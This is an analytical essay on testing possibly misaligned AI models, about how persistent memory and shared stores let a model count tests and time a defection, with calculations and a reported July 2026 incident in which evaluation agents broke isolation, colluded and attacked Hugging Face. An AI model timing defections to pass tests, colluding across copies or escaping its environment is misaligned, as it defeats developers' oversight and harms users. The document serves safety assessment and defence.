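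Defections look less like independent chance events when all uses share the same trigger. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that the developer's standing instructions contain a phrase that makes the model defect in 1% of uses, and that the model never defects without it. The average rate is again 0.001. But the chance of at least one defection in 1,000 uses is 10%, instead of 63% for independent draws, and cutting to 100 uses lowers it only to 6.3%. If the phrase is present, 100 uses are still likely to include a defection. Testing with the exact instructions that customers will use is more effective than reducing use, because 1,000 such tests would almost certainly reveal a 1% defection rate.

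Within a long episode, a model can also see its earlier choices, so its draws are no longer independent. Foster had models make ten choices in a row while showing them their previous ones. When told to choose a letter with probability one-third, Gemma 4, an open-weight Google model, chose it exactly three times in 44 of 48 sequences, compared with about 12 expected from independent draws. *Failure to Mix* (2025) found a similar tendency in five models that produced a series of ones and zeros in one output. Their totals usually clustered around one "1" in ten.

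An agent that filled quotas in this way would be more dangerous per episode than its average rate implies. If it has ten opportunities in an episode and defects in each with an independent probability of 0.1, it defects at least once in 65% of episodes. If it instead defects in exactly one of the ten, it defects in every episode. Running fewer episodes would then lower the total number of defections, but even a single episode would still include one.

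## How persistent memory and shared state restore timing

A model can already look back at what it has done within one long episode. A store that survives from one episode to the next lets it look back across all its uses. Kovařík and colleagues point out that being unable to tell testing from deployment is equivalent to being unable to recall having completed the tests. A model that can recall completing the tests can therefore comply until they end and defect afterwards, even if every request looks the same.

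### What memory is worth

*The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games*, by Berker, Tewolde and colleagues, defines the *value of recall* as the payoff possible for a player with perfect memory divided by the payoff possible without it. For the absent-minded driver this is 3, because he gets 4 with memory and at most 4/3 without it.

In the comparison, the player regains everything it once knew or did but learns nothing it never observed. In one of the paper's examples, the player earns 2/3 without memory, 3/2 with it, and 2 if it also learns the result of a random event it never saw. The value of recall is the ratio of the first two payoffs, 2.25. Including the unseen result would raise it to 3.

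Berker and colleagues prove that there are only two kinds of situation in which memory can help a lone player who plays optimally. In the first, the player learns a random outcome that she needs later. For example, she sees which of n options was picked at random and has to name it twice. Without memory, she gets the second answer right only one time in n. A deployed model would be in her position if it saw a password in one episode and needed it in another. The second situation, absentmindedness, is the one that affects timing.

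Their *absentmindedness coefficient* measures how hard it is to carry out a given sequence of actions without memory. If the sequence passes through one information set several times, we raise each action's share of those visits to the power of the number of times the sequence uses it, then multiply the results. The product is the player's chance of completing the sequence if it mixes its actions in the best proportions. If chance plays no part in the game, the value of recall is at most 1 divided by the coefficient of the best outcome.

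To get home, the driver has to continue once and exit once in two visits, so the coefficient is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 and the limit is 4. The actual value is 3 because he gets a small payoff at the motel on some of the trips that go wrong.

In the worst case, a player must choose left in the first half of n rounds and right in the second half, and a single mistake ends the game. A player with memory always succeeds, but one without it can do no better than toss a fair coin each round. The chance of success is then 2^−n, or about one in a million for 20 rounds.

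Complying in 1,000 tests and then defecting is much easier than that, because nearly all the actions are the same. The coefficient is

(1,000/1,001)^1,000 × 1/1,001 ≈ 1/2,720

Memory is therefore worth a factor of about 2,720 to a model that has one deployed use and wants to defect in it. The factor is the same for the coding assistant with its 10,000 uses, because each use adds the same amount to its payoff. With memory, the assistant passes every test and defects 10,000 times. Without it, the average is 3.7. (These figures, like most of the numerical examples below, are new calculations and not published results.)

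The less a developer uses a model that needs only one success, the more the model gains from memory, because memory cancels the reduction in risk from lower use. Without memory, the model's chance of success is 72% at 10,000 expected uses, 25% at 1,000 and 3.5% at 100. With memory, it always succeeds, so the value of recall is 1.4, 4 and 29 respectively.

Reducing use still limits the damage from a model that remembers and gains from every defection. If the company uses its assistant 1,000 times instead of 10,000, it gets 1,000 security holes instead of 10,000.

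### How much memory the model needs

The whole factor of 2,720 comes from distinguishing episodes during the tests from episodes after them. A single bit can record whether the tests are over, but something has to change that bit at the right time. If the model has to do this by counting, it needs ten bits, which can hold 1,024 different values.

A model with fewer bits of memory can still time its defection roughly. An abstract model might store only a stage number. In each episode it moves to the next stage with a small fixed probability, and it defects when it leaves the last one. The memoryless model is the case with one stage. With k stages, the total wait is the sum of k random waits, and the long ones partly offset the short ones. The relative spread of the total wait (its standard deviation divided by its average) is about 1/√k.

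A store with k states cannot time a long wait more precisely than this. Arnold (2008), in *Majorization*, credits Aldous and Shepp with the 1987 proof that equal stages in a row give the smallest relative spread for a given number of states. *Phase-type representations for Strong Stability Preserving Runge--Kutta methods* (2026) restates the limit and adds that only equal stages reach it, even if the starting state is random. In biology, *Solving stochastic gene expression models using queueing theory* (2023) recommends the distribution that equal stages produce for processes that take a nearly fixed time, because its relative spread is the smallest available.

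The same limit applies to clocks. *Quantum clocks are more precise than classical ones* (2018) describes a ladder clock that climbs through d states and then ticks. Its accuracy is d, the most a classical clock with d states can achieve, where accuracy is 1 divided by the square of the relative spread. These results treat time as continuous, which is a good approximation when each stage lasts many episodes.

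The table gives the highest possible chance that a model with equal stages first defects after 1,000 tests and within the planned uses. The model's behavior can depend on how many uses are expected.

| Stages | Memory needed | Relative spread of the wait | 10,000 uses | 1,000 uses | 100 uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 100% | 72% | 25% | 3.5% |
| 2 | 1 bit | 71% | 88% | 36% | 5% |
| 4 | 2 bits | 50% | 98% | 50% | 7% |
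| 8 | 3 bits | 35% | 99.9% | 67% | 11% |
| 16 | 4 bits | 25% | practically 100% | 83% | 15% |
| Exact count | 10 bits | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Adding memory reduces safety gradually, and the effect depends on how long the model will be in use. Over 10,000 uses, the target is wide enough that two bits of memory work almost as well as an exact count. Over 100 uses, the target is narrow, and even with four bits the model has only a 15% chance of hitting it. Cutting use from 1,000 to 100 lowers the risk by a factor of 7 if the model has no memory and by 5.5 if it has four bits, and only an exact count removes this benefit completely.

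An exact count also makes randomness unnecessary. The model only has to read the count and compare it with another number, instead of sampling a low probability accurately.

### One store for many copies

Timing can return even if no single copy of a model has its own memory. Tewolde and colleagues describe a team that cannot communicate freely as a single "meta-player", like the organisation in Isbell's reading of imperfect recall. Berker and colleagues conclude that improving the team's communication amounts to improving that one player's recall.

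If all copies of a misaligned model can read and write one store, the team of copies can use it as a single player would use its memory. Any copy's entry can split an information set if it changes what a later copy sees. A shared store also lets copies take different roles, which identical copies with identical inputs can't do. For example, one copy can record that it has defected, and the rest can then comply.

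Copies of an agent can start with the same memory without sharing one afterward. Chen and colleagues mention that a developer could run an agent for a while, pause it, and start many copies from that point. Each copy would remember the same past but not know what the others had done since, so its memory would not help it count the later uses. The copies could time misbehavior across all their uses only if they shared a memory that kept updating as they worked.

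Many memory stores are shared by only some copies of a model. Suppose the coding assistant has 100 customers with 100 uses each, and each customer has a private store. The company arranges its 1,000 tests as ten complete customer histories. The assistant cannot tell a test history from a real one, but within a history it can remember what it decided at the start. It does best by giving each history a 1 in 11 chance of being chosen and defecting in every use of the chosen ones, because once a history contains one defection, more defections in it add no risk.

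The assistant then passes the tests 39% of the time. If it passes, it defects 909 times, all against about nine customers. Counting the cases in which it fails, the average is 350 defections, compared with 3.7 for an assistant without memory and 10,000 for one with a common store. Each customer's history now acts as one long episode, so the company has in effect run ten tests instead of 1,000.

Reduced use still helps in this case, but only if the company serves fewer customers. If it cuts the number of customers from 100 to ten, the chance that an assistant that has passed will defect against anyone falls from practically 100% to 61%. If it keeps all 100 customers and cuts each one's use from 100 to ten, the chance stays at practically 100%.

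A model also has to be able to trust its memory store to use it for timing. A developer who can edit the store could begin some tests with a false record showing that testing ended long ago. If such records look real, the model again cannot tell tests from deployment. Chen and colleagues say that agents unsure whether their memory is reliable remain to be studied. They also warn that running an AI repeatedly with altered memories may be unethical if such systems turn out to have welfare.

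### Why a developer then learns nothing from tests

In Chen and colleagues' Proposition 5, the model remembers everything and the developer makes no binding promises. Under these conditions, tests don't help the developer, which can do no better than decide based on its initial estimate of how likely the model is to be misaligned.

The argument starts at the last possible test and works backwards. If the developer will run at most 1,000 tests, a model that remembers all 1,000 can infer that the next episode is real, so a misaligned one will defect in it. A clean record does not reassure the developer, because a misaligned model that could predict the tests would have complied in all of them. So after the last test, the developer deploys only if it would have deployed without any tests.

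If it would not, there will be no deployment after 1,000 tests, and the largest number of tests that matters becomes 999. The same argument applies to 999, and so on down to zero. Chen and colleagues argue that removing the upper limit would not make the tests work. A misaligned model would still have a best reply in which it defects with certainty in some episode, and the developer would refuse to deploy it there.

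The developer's loss depends on how worried it was initially. Suppose a defecting model does it as much harm as a complying one does good. The developer then deploys an untested model if the chance of misalignment is below 50%, and never deploys one if the chance is higher. If a failure does a million times as much harm as a success does good, the chance has to be below about one in a million. With a forgetful model, the developer could have started from a much more pessimistic estimate and used tests to decide whether to deploy, at least if a misaligned model would rather stay undeployed than comply.

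### A random number of tests

A developer that can make a binding promise can counter the model's memory by drawing the number of tests at random and keeping the result secret (Chen and colleagues, Proposition 4). A model with a perfect memory can then count the episodes it has been through, but cannot determine whether the current one is a test.

Suppose the developer runs from 0 to 99 tests, with each number equally likely, and then gives the model one real task if its record is clean. A misaligned model gets 9 for defecting on the real task and −1 for complying. If it defects in its first episode, that episode is real with probability 1/100, so its expected payoff is 0.09. If it waits for the second, it has the same 1/100 chance of defecting on the real task, but also a 1/100 chance of having already complied on it, so its expected payoff is 0.08. Each further delay lowers its expected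 payoff by another 0.01. It therefore defects in the first episode, and the developer catches it 99% of the time.

The developer can make the chance of catching the model as high as it likes by widening the range, but that chance rises far more slowly than it would if the model had no memory. A memoryless model with the same payoffs would survive 99 tests about once in 92,000 attempts, whereas the model with memory gets through once in 100.

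The developer can also recover the disciplining effect, in which a misaligned model complies often enough to be worth deploying. To do this, the developer makes each possible number of tests slightly more likely than the one before. The model then prefers to comply until the last possible episode and defect there. With the payoffs above and a large maximum number of tests, it complies on the real task about 90% of the time, as it would without memory.

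This argument depends heavily on the assumption that there is only one real task. Suppose the coding assistant remembers its episodes and knows that the company will run at most 1,000 tests before 10,000 uses. It can comply for 1,000 episodes, however many tests the company drew. By then it is certainly in deployment, with at least 9,000 uses left.

To prevent this, the maximum possible number of tests has to be far larger than the number of planned uses. If the number of tests is equally likely to be anything up to a million, any moment the assistant picks has about a 1% chance of falling within its 10,000 deployed uses. The company would then have to run half a million tests on average, or 50 for every deployed use.

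### Why the promise is hard to keep

A random number of tests deters the model only if the developer always runs exactly the number drawn. In the example with 0 to 99 tests, the draw is zero one time in 100, and the developer then has to deploy a model it has never tested, knowing that a misaligned model will defect in that first episode. A developer with serious doubts would rather break its promise and run a test. But if the model expects that, it will treat its first episode as a test and comply, and the scheme begins to fail as Proposition 5 describes.

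The corresponding promise is much easier to keep with a forgetful model, because the developer never has to deploy blindly. At most, it has to reject a model that defected in a test but would still be worth deploying, and even this conflict disappears when only aligned models are worth deploying. Chen and colleagues therefore conclude that without commitment, "imperfect recall is necessary for testing to be helpful".

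Removing memory is the more dependable method for a developer that doubts it will follow through on its plans, or whose promises the model has no reason to believe. The developer could still add a secret random draw.

### When memory leaves both sides worse off

A misaligned model does not always gain from memory. Berker and colleagues give the example of Alice, who has a small sum of money, and Bobble, an investment bot that offers a free trial. If Bobble defects during the trial, it gets nothing and Alice receives a little compensation. If it cooperates, it gains access to her money. It can then invest the money, for a payoff of 2 to itself and 1 to Alice, or steal it, for a payoff of 3 to itself and nothing to her.

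Suppose Bobble cannot remember whether the trial is over. If it defects with probability p, its expected payoff is

(1 − p)(2 + p) = 2 − p − p²

which is highest at p = 0. The extra 1 that it could steal isn't worth the risk of losing 2 in the trial. Bobble therefore always cooperates, and Alice can safely sign up.

With a memory, Bobble would cooperate in the trial and then take the money. Alice would foresee this and leave with her small sum, so Bobble would get nothing. Its value of recall is 0/2, or zero. A bot in this position would be better off if it could show Alice that it forgets.

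The example works only if Bobble gains something from cooperating. A coding assistant that cares only about defections can also lose from having a memory, but only if the memory makes the company refuse to deploy it. An aligned model that would have passed every test and served the company well can lose for the same reason. If the company thinks misalignment is more likely than not and can learn nothing from tests, it may not deploy any model.

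Developers could try to give a model only the memories it needs for its work, but Berker and colleagues show that choosing well among partial memories can be very hard. They consider a single player who can make only a limited number of extra distinctions between situations. Finding the distinctions that would raise its payoff most is NP-hard, even with a program that instantly gives the best payoff for any version of the game.

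In the testing game, the most useful thing for the model to remember is whether testing has ended, which is worth as much as a complete memory. In a system with many kinds of task and many stores, the model and the developer may both be unable to work out which entries matter most for timing. The developer still has an upper limit on what the model can gain, because a model that plays its best strategy against a fixed testing policy can't gain more from a partial memory than from a perfect one.

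Some kinds of memory could even help the developer. Chen and colleagues suggest that a developer that relies on disciplining might benefit from telling the model whether it has already defected, because the model would then have more reason to comply.

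## Judging whether a deployment is stateless and crediting a cut in use

Memory depends on the software around a model, so the same weights can be stateless in one product and have access to earlier work in another. An assessor therefore has to judge each deployment separately. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. If that argument relies on statelessness, the assessor has to check every place where information from one episode could reach another.

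### Where state persists

The table lists the main places as of 2026. *Memory in ChatGPT* describes the memory of OpenAI's chatbot. *How Claude remembers your project* covers Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, and *What Claude Tag remembers* covers its assistant for workplace chat channels, now in public beta. Anthropic's *Memory tool* is for developers who build their own applications. The row on messages between agents draws on OpenAI's technical report on the July 2026 incident described below.

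| Where state persists | Who can write | Who can read | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's memory | ChatGPT and the user | ChatGPT, in the same user's later chats | Until the user deletes it from every source |
| Claude Code's notes to itself | Claude | Claude, in later sessions on the same code repository | Until someone deletes the files |
| Memory tool files | Claude, through the developer's application | Claude, in later sessions | As long as the developer keeps them |
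| Transcripts of earlier Claude Tag sessions | Claude and the people in the channel | Claude, in later sessions in that channel | As long as the service keeps them |
| Claude Tag's workspace memory | Claude, when working in a public channel | Claude, in public and private channels | Until someone removes the entry |
| Code repositories and logs | People and agents with write access, and automatic logging | Anyone with read access, including later agents | As long as anyone keeps a copy |
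| Messages between agents | Agents working together on a task | The same agents | The length of the task, unless an agent saves them |
| Training on earlier outputs | The developer, who selects the data | Every copy of the newly trained model | As long as anyone uses that model |

These stores can hold far more information than a model needs to time a failure. Claude Code starts each session with a fresh context, but then loads up to 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of its own notes. Twenty-five kilobytes is about 200,000 bits, and ten bits are enough to count 1,000 tests. Note-taking is on by default, and Claude decides what to save. A developer can turn it off in the project settings.

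Read access can be wider than write access. In a private channel, Claude Tag saves only to that channel's own store, but it can also read the workspace memory. Copies in every channel could therefore learn that testing is over from a single entry made in a public channel. An assessor who checked only where the private channels save their notes would miss this.

Some settings look stateless but are not. A temporary chat in ChatGPT creates no memories, but users can choose a personalised version that can read existing ones. The unpersonalised version is closer to a stateless episode, though ChatGPT may still use limited context from earlier conversations for safety in rare, high-risk situations. If the user saves a temporary chat, it becomes an ordinary one and can add to memory.

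Clearing a store can also leave copies behind. When a user deletes a chat, any saved memory that ChatGPT made from it may remain. To remove the information completely, the user also has to delete it from other chats, files and connected apps. OpenAI warns that the summary of what ChatGPT remembers may be incomplete, so an assessor cannot show from it alone that the memory is empty.

Code repositories can hold state even when every memory feature is off. Teams share Claude Code's standing instructions through version control, which also preserves earlier versions of files. OpenAI reviewed how its models cheated on training tasks and found that most cases involved looking up answers on public websites or in version history. Logs can also hold state if a later episode can read them. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days, but a model could not use them to time a failure if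 only staff could see them.

Some communication between copies is intended. OpenAI trains its frontier models to delegate parts of a task to subagents and exchange information with them through an official tool. An assessor can treat such a group as one episode if it leaves nothing for the next group.

Further training passes information on more slowly. OpenAI may use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models if the user leaves the relevant setting on. By default, it does not train on content from business accounts. Further training does not affect copies already deployed, but a later model could learn from old transcripts what deployed requests look like and how much use to expect. The developer should therefore test that model and assess its deployment from scratch.

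### The failure of isolation in July 2026

A system can also have state that its developer never intended. In July 2026, OpenAI ran cybersecurity evaluations in which each agent was supposed to work in isolation. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

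The agents in these runs could tell each other what they had learned, so 1,200 such runs might provide far less evidence than 1,200 independent tests. An assessor who relied on the intended design would still have counted each run as a separate episode.

OpenAI later traced the first message between runs that were supposed to be isolated to 12 May. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an evaluation whose agents were communicating, but the on-call team advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. OpenAI took the affected system offline on 5 July, added restrictions and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July. The next day, agents found another way to communicate, so closing one channel did not show that the runs were isolated.

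The agents were trying to get passing scores, not waiting for testing to end, so the incident is evidence that isolation can fail but not that a model has timed a failure. OpenAI had also turned off some of the safeguards it uses in its products, and it later found that its production setup can make models over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in this evaluation. That gives some reassurance about customer products but less about internal research, where OpenAI often runs models without those safeguards.

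The failure was also concentrated in hard tasks. OpenAI found 198 tasks, out of the evaluation's 898, that no model had ever solved. These made up 22% of all the tasks but 93% of those that the agents discussed with each other. Agents were more likely to join in when they had longer to reason. An isolation check that used only short, easy tasks could therefore miss the problem.

METR's count is approximate. Its investigators spent six days at OpenAI, and their data omitted a small fraction of the relevant communication. They also had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. These limitations do not affect the main finding, because even a few working messages would have broken the intended isolation.

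OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring to cover all training runs that use reinforcement learning on its frontier models, as well as evaluations, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. When OpenAI replayed the July activity, the new system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their restricted environment, and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This was a fairly easy test, because OpenAI had expanded the system in response to that incident. Isolation failed again in a separate case in September, when a model in training reached the live internet. The system flagged it within 15 minutes.

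### How much credit to give

An assessor who is unsure whether a system is stateless can average over the two possibilities. Let s be the probability that the system is *effectively stateless*, meaning that nothing carried over from other episodes, and nothing in the input, lets the model time its failure. (The same letter stood earlier for the chance that testers notice a defection.) For a misaligned model, the risk of at least one defection is

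s × (random-like risk) + (1 − s) × (timed risk)

The calculations below are new. They assume a model that needs only one success, has passed 1,000 tests and anticipates how much it will be used. If the system is stateless, its risk is 91% at 10,000 uses and 9.1% at 100. For a timed failure, the calculations cautiously assume a 100% risk at either level, although a model with little memory might fail to act at the right time.

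Suppose that, after the tests, the assessor gives a 90% probability that the system is stateless. The risk at 10,000 uses is

0.9 × 0.909 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.918

and at 100 uses it is

0.9 × 0.091 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.182

The cut therefore lowers the risk from 92% to 18%, or about fivefold. The same cut would lower the risk tenfold if the system were certainly stateless. Further cuts help less and less because the risk can't fall below 1 − s, so even a single use would leave it at 10%.

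The result is different if each defection does limited harm and the model gains from every one. In 10,000 uses, a stateless model then defects ten times on average, while one with memory defects every time. With s at 0.9, the expected number of defections is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 10,000, or about 1,009. At 100 uses it is about ten. The hundredfold cut in use still reduces the expected damage a hundredfold, so uncertainty about memory doesn't reduce the credit for the cut. It does raise the estimate of the remaining damage, nearly all of which comes from the possibility that the system has memory.

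### Why clean tests lower s

It matters whether the assessor estimated s before or after testing. A misaligned model that can time its failure always passes the tests, while a stateless one sometimes defects in them. If the model is misaligned, a clean record therefore makes it more likely that it has memory.

Suppose that s is 0.9 before the tests and that the developer plans 100 uses. Imagine 1,000 misaligned systems that fit this description:

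1. On average, 900 are stateless and 100 can time their failures.
2. A stateless model that expects 100 uses passes all 1,000 tests with probability 39%, so about 347 of the 900 pass. All 100 of the others pass.
3. Of the 447 that pass, 347 are stateless. The updated value of s is 347/447, or 78%.
4. About 32 of the 347 stateless systems defect at least once in 100 uses, as do all 100 of the others. The risk is therefore 132/447, or 29%.

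With 10,000 planned uses, a stateless model passes 79% of the time. About 708 stateless systems and 100 others pass, which puts s at 88%. About 644 of those stateless systems and all 100 of the others defect, so the risk is 92%. Cutting use to 100 now lowers the risk only about threefold, from 92% to 29%.

In general, if a stateless misaligned model passes with probability a, the updated value is

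s × a / (s × a + 1 − s)

The table shows how the credit for the cut from 10,000 to 100 uses depends on s.

| Value of s | Risk before and after the cut, if s is the value after testing | Risk falls by a factor of | Risk before and after the cut, if s is the value before testing | Risk falls by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% to 9.1% | 10 | 91% to 9.1% | 10 |
| 0.99 | 91% to 10% | 9 | 91% to 11% | 8 |
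| 0.9 | 92% to 18% | 5 | 92% to 29% | 3 |
| 0.5 | 95% to 55% | 1.8 | 96% to 75% | 1.3 |

More tests do not solve this problem. If the developer runs 10,000 tests before the 100 uses, the risk falls only from 29% to 24%. A stateless model's chance of passing stays above 36.8% and the systems with memory all still pass, so the risk stays above 23% however many tests the developer runs.

An unannounced cut does better. If the model still expects 10,000 uses, the risk at 100 uses is 14% instead of 29%.

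These figures all assume that the model is misaligned. Clean tests also make misalignment less likely, which partly offsets the fall in s. Suppose the odds of misalignment are even before testing, and s is 0.9. After 1,000 clean tests, the overall risk is 41% with 10,000 planned uses and 9.1% with 100. If the system were certain to be stateless, the risks would be 40% and 2.5%. The possibility of memory therefore hardly changes the risk at 10,000 uses but more than triples it at 100.

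The updated value of 78% also applies only if the model is misaligned. An aligned model passes whether or not it has memory, so its clean record is no evidence of whether the system is stateless. If the model is as likely to be misaligned as not, and 100 uses are planned, the overall probability that the system is stateless falls only from 90% to 86%.

### Evidence that would raise s

Tests of the model's behaviour can't raise s, so the assessor needs evidence about the system around the model. The assessor can start with a complete record of what the software puts into each request and where the model can write. Statelessness is most likely when requests have fixed instructions, no stored conversation and no tools. Each tool that can write where later episodes can read makes it less likely. The inputs must also lack dates and other signs that testing is over.

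The developer can then try to pass information between episodes, for example by putting a random number in one episode and checking whether the model can produce it in another. Ordinary runs would reveal only the channels the model happened to use. For a harder check, the developer could instruct a capable model to get the number across by any available means. After July, the check should include long runs and tasks the model cannot complete as intended.

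OpenAI is developing tools that use its own models to test its research environments regularly. It argues that a single test is not enough, because people keep changing these systems and can open gaps by accident. An assessment of statelessness therefore needs a date and a description of the setup, and adding a tool or shared service is a reason to repeat the assessment.

A good isolation check can restore much of the credit. Suppose s is 0.9 after the behavioural tests, and the developer then runs a check that would find an existing channel four times in five. If it finds none, the probability that the system is stateless rises to

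0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2) = 0.978

The risk at 100 uses falls from 18% to 11%, so cutting use from 10,000 to 100 reduces the risk by a factor of eight instead of five. Repeating the same check would add less than this calculation suggests, because a check that missed a channel once is likely to miss it again. A check by a different team or method would add more.

Layers of protection are also prone to common-cause failure, meaning they can fail together if they rely on the same faulty service. OpenAI concluded from the incident that developers need several overlapping, independent controls and should not assume that any one is fully robust.

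Monitoring can also provide evidence that runs are not communicating, if it would detect such communication and people would act on the alert. In June, OpenAI had an alert, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not recognise its significance. The company now plans to make unauthorised coordination between runs a trigger for escalation. A developer could test its monitoring by planting harmless messages between runs and recording how many its staff identify. Finding no other messages is strong evidence only if staff catch nearly all the planted ones.

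Outside investigators can help establish how far a suspected failure went. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigations to cover whether instances of a model colluded and whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour. Collusion would show that the instances had shared state, and reinforcement would make later versions more likely to look for a way to share it.

OpenAI's review gives some reason to expect this. In one of the training runs for the main model in the incident, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but the rate of more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to, rose sharply. An isolation check on an early version of a model may therefore overstate how well the same barriers will contain the finished one.

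### How published assessments treat memory

Kovařík and colleagues cover both a model without memory and one that always knows whether it is being tested, but they do not estimate how likely either case is. Their work therefore gives the two risks in the mixture formula but not s.

They place the burden of proof on developers. They want developers to design evaluations that would still work if the model adjusted its behaviour to pass, unless there is compelling evidence that the model's relevant abilities are limited and that nothing else, such as selection, could make it behave strategically. By the same standard, a developer that wanted full credit for reduced use would need positive evidence that the deployment is stateless.

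Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 claims, among other things, that the model cannot undermine the assessment of its alignment. In support of this claim, the report considers whether the model recognises evaluations and how realistic they are. Both affect whether a model can time its misbehaviour, but a model with memory can defeat even perfectly realistic tests.

METR's (2026) review of that report lists the eight ways Anthropic thinks the model could contribute to catastrophe. Anthropic estimates how strongly mitigating factors reduce each risk. Three of the eight involve effects that outlast an episode: backdoors in code to help future misaligned models, poisoned training data, and a rogue copy that keeps running inside the company. In these three cases, persistence is part of the harm as well as a way to time it.

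In its pilot report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic described the overall risk as "very low, but not completely negligible". That description does not give an assessor a probability of statelessness to put into the formula. The values of 0.9 and 0.99 used here are only illustrative. A developer could avoid false precision by reporting the credit for a range of probabilities and explaining what evidence supports that range.

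### When memory is worth the lost credit

Memory makes assistants more useful. Claude Code's notes save users from making the same correction twice, and the memory tool lets an agent on a long job keep only what it needs in its context. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* gives OpenAI's own measurements of ChatGPT's memory in 2025 and 2026. Factual recall rose from 67.9% to 82.8%, and the rate of following users' preferences rose from 55.3% to 71.3%. These figures compare two versions of memory, so they don't measure how much better ChatGPT is with memory than without it.

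Whether this is worth the lost credit depends on how much the developer relies on low use for safety. Suppose a model that has passed its tests has a 1% chance of being misaligned, one defection would do $100 million of damage, and each use is worth $1,000.

| Planned uses | Value of the work | Expected damage without memory | Expected damage with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $100,000 | $91,000 | $1 million |
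| 10,000 | $10 million | $909,000 | $1 million |

In the small pilot, memory adds $909,000 to the expected damage, so it would have to make the work about ten times as valuable to be worthwhile. In the larger deployment, it adds only $91,000, and a 1% increase in the work's value would more than cover that. A developer that restricts a model because of doubts about its alignment therefore has the most to lose from giving it memory.

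This comparison assumes that the first defection does all the damage. If each defection does separate harm, memory can make a large deployment far more harmful.

Developers can keep some of the usefulness of memory without giving up all the credit for a cut in use. Claude Code separates the instructions that people write from the notes that Claude writes. If a developer fixed the instructions before testing and used the same text in deployment, the instructions would not reveal whether the model was being tested. The model would still know the project's conventions but, without its own notes, could not keep a count of past uses. People would have to leave out remarks that revealed how long the model had been in use.

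If the model needs to learn from its work, the developer can limit which requests share a memory store. For example, ChatGPT offers memory that stays within a single project. As with private customer stores, the assessor should then count projects rather than requests. If the developer runs 1,000 test requests in ten projects and then a pilot of 100 requests in five more, the risk from a misaligned model that has passed the tests is 5/(10 + 5), or 33%, compared with 9.1% if each request were a separate episode.

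Replacing memory with longer episodes doesn't avoid the problem. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that long-running models can solve difficult, open-ended problems, but that their persistence gives them more opportunities to take unwanted actions. During limited internal use of one such model, OpenAI saw failures that its earlier evaluations had not captured and paused access. It restored limited access after adding evaluations and monitoring that covered the model's whole course of action. A developer that counted each of these long runs as a single use would have to make its test runs just as long.
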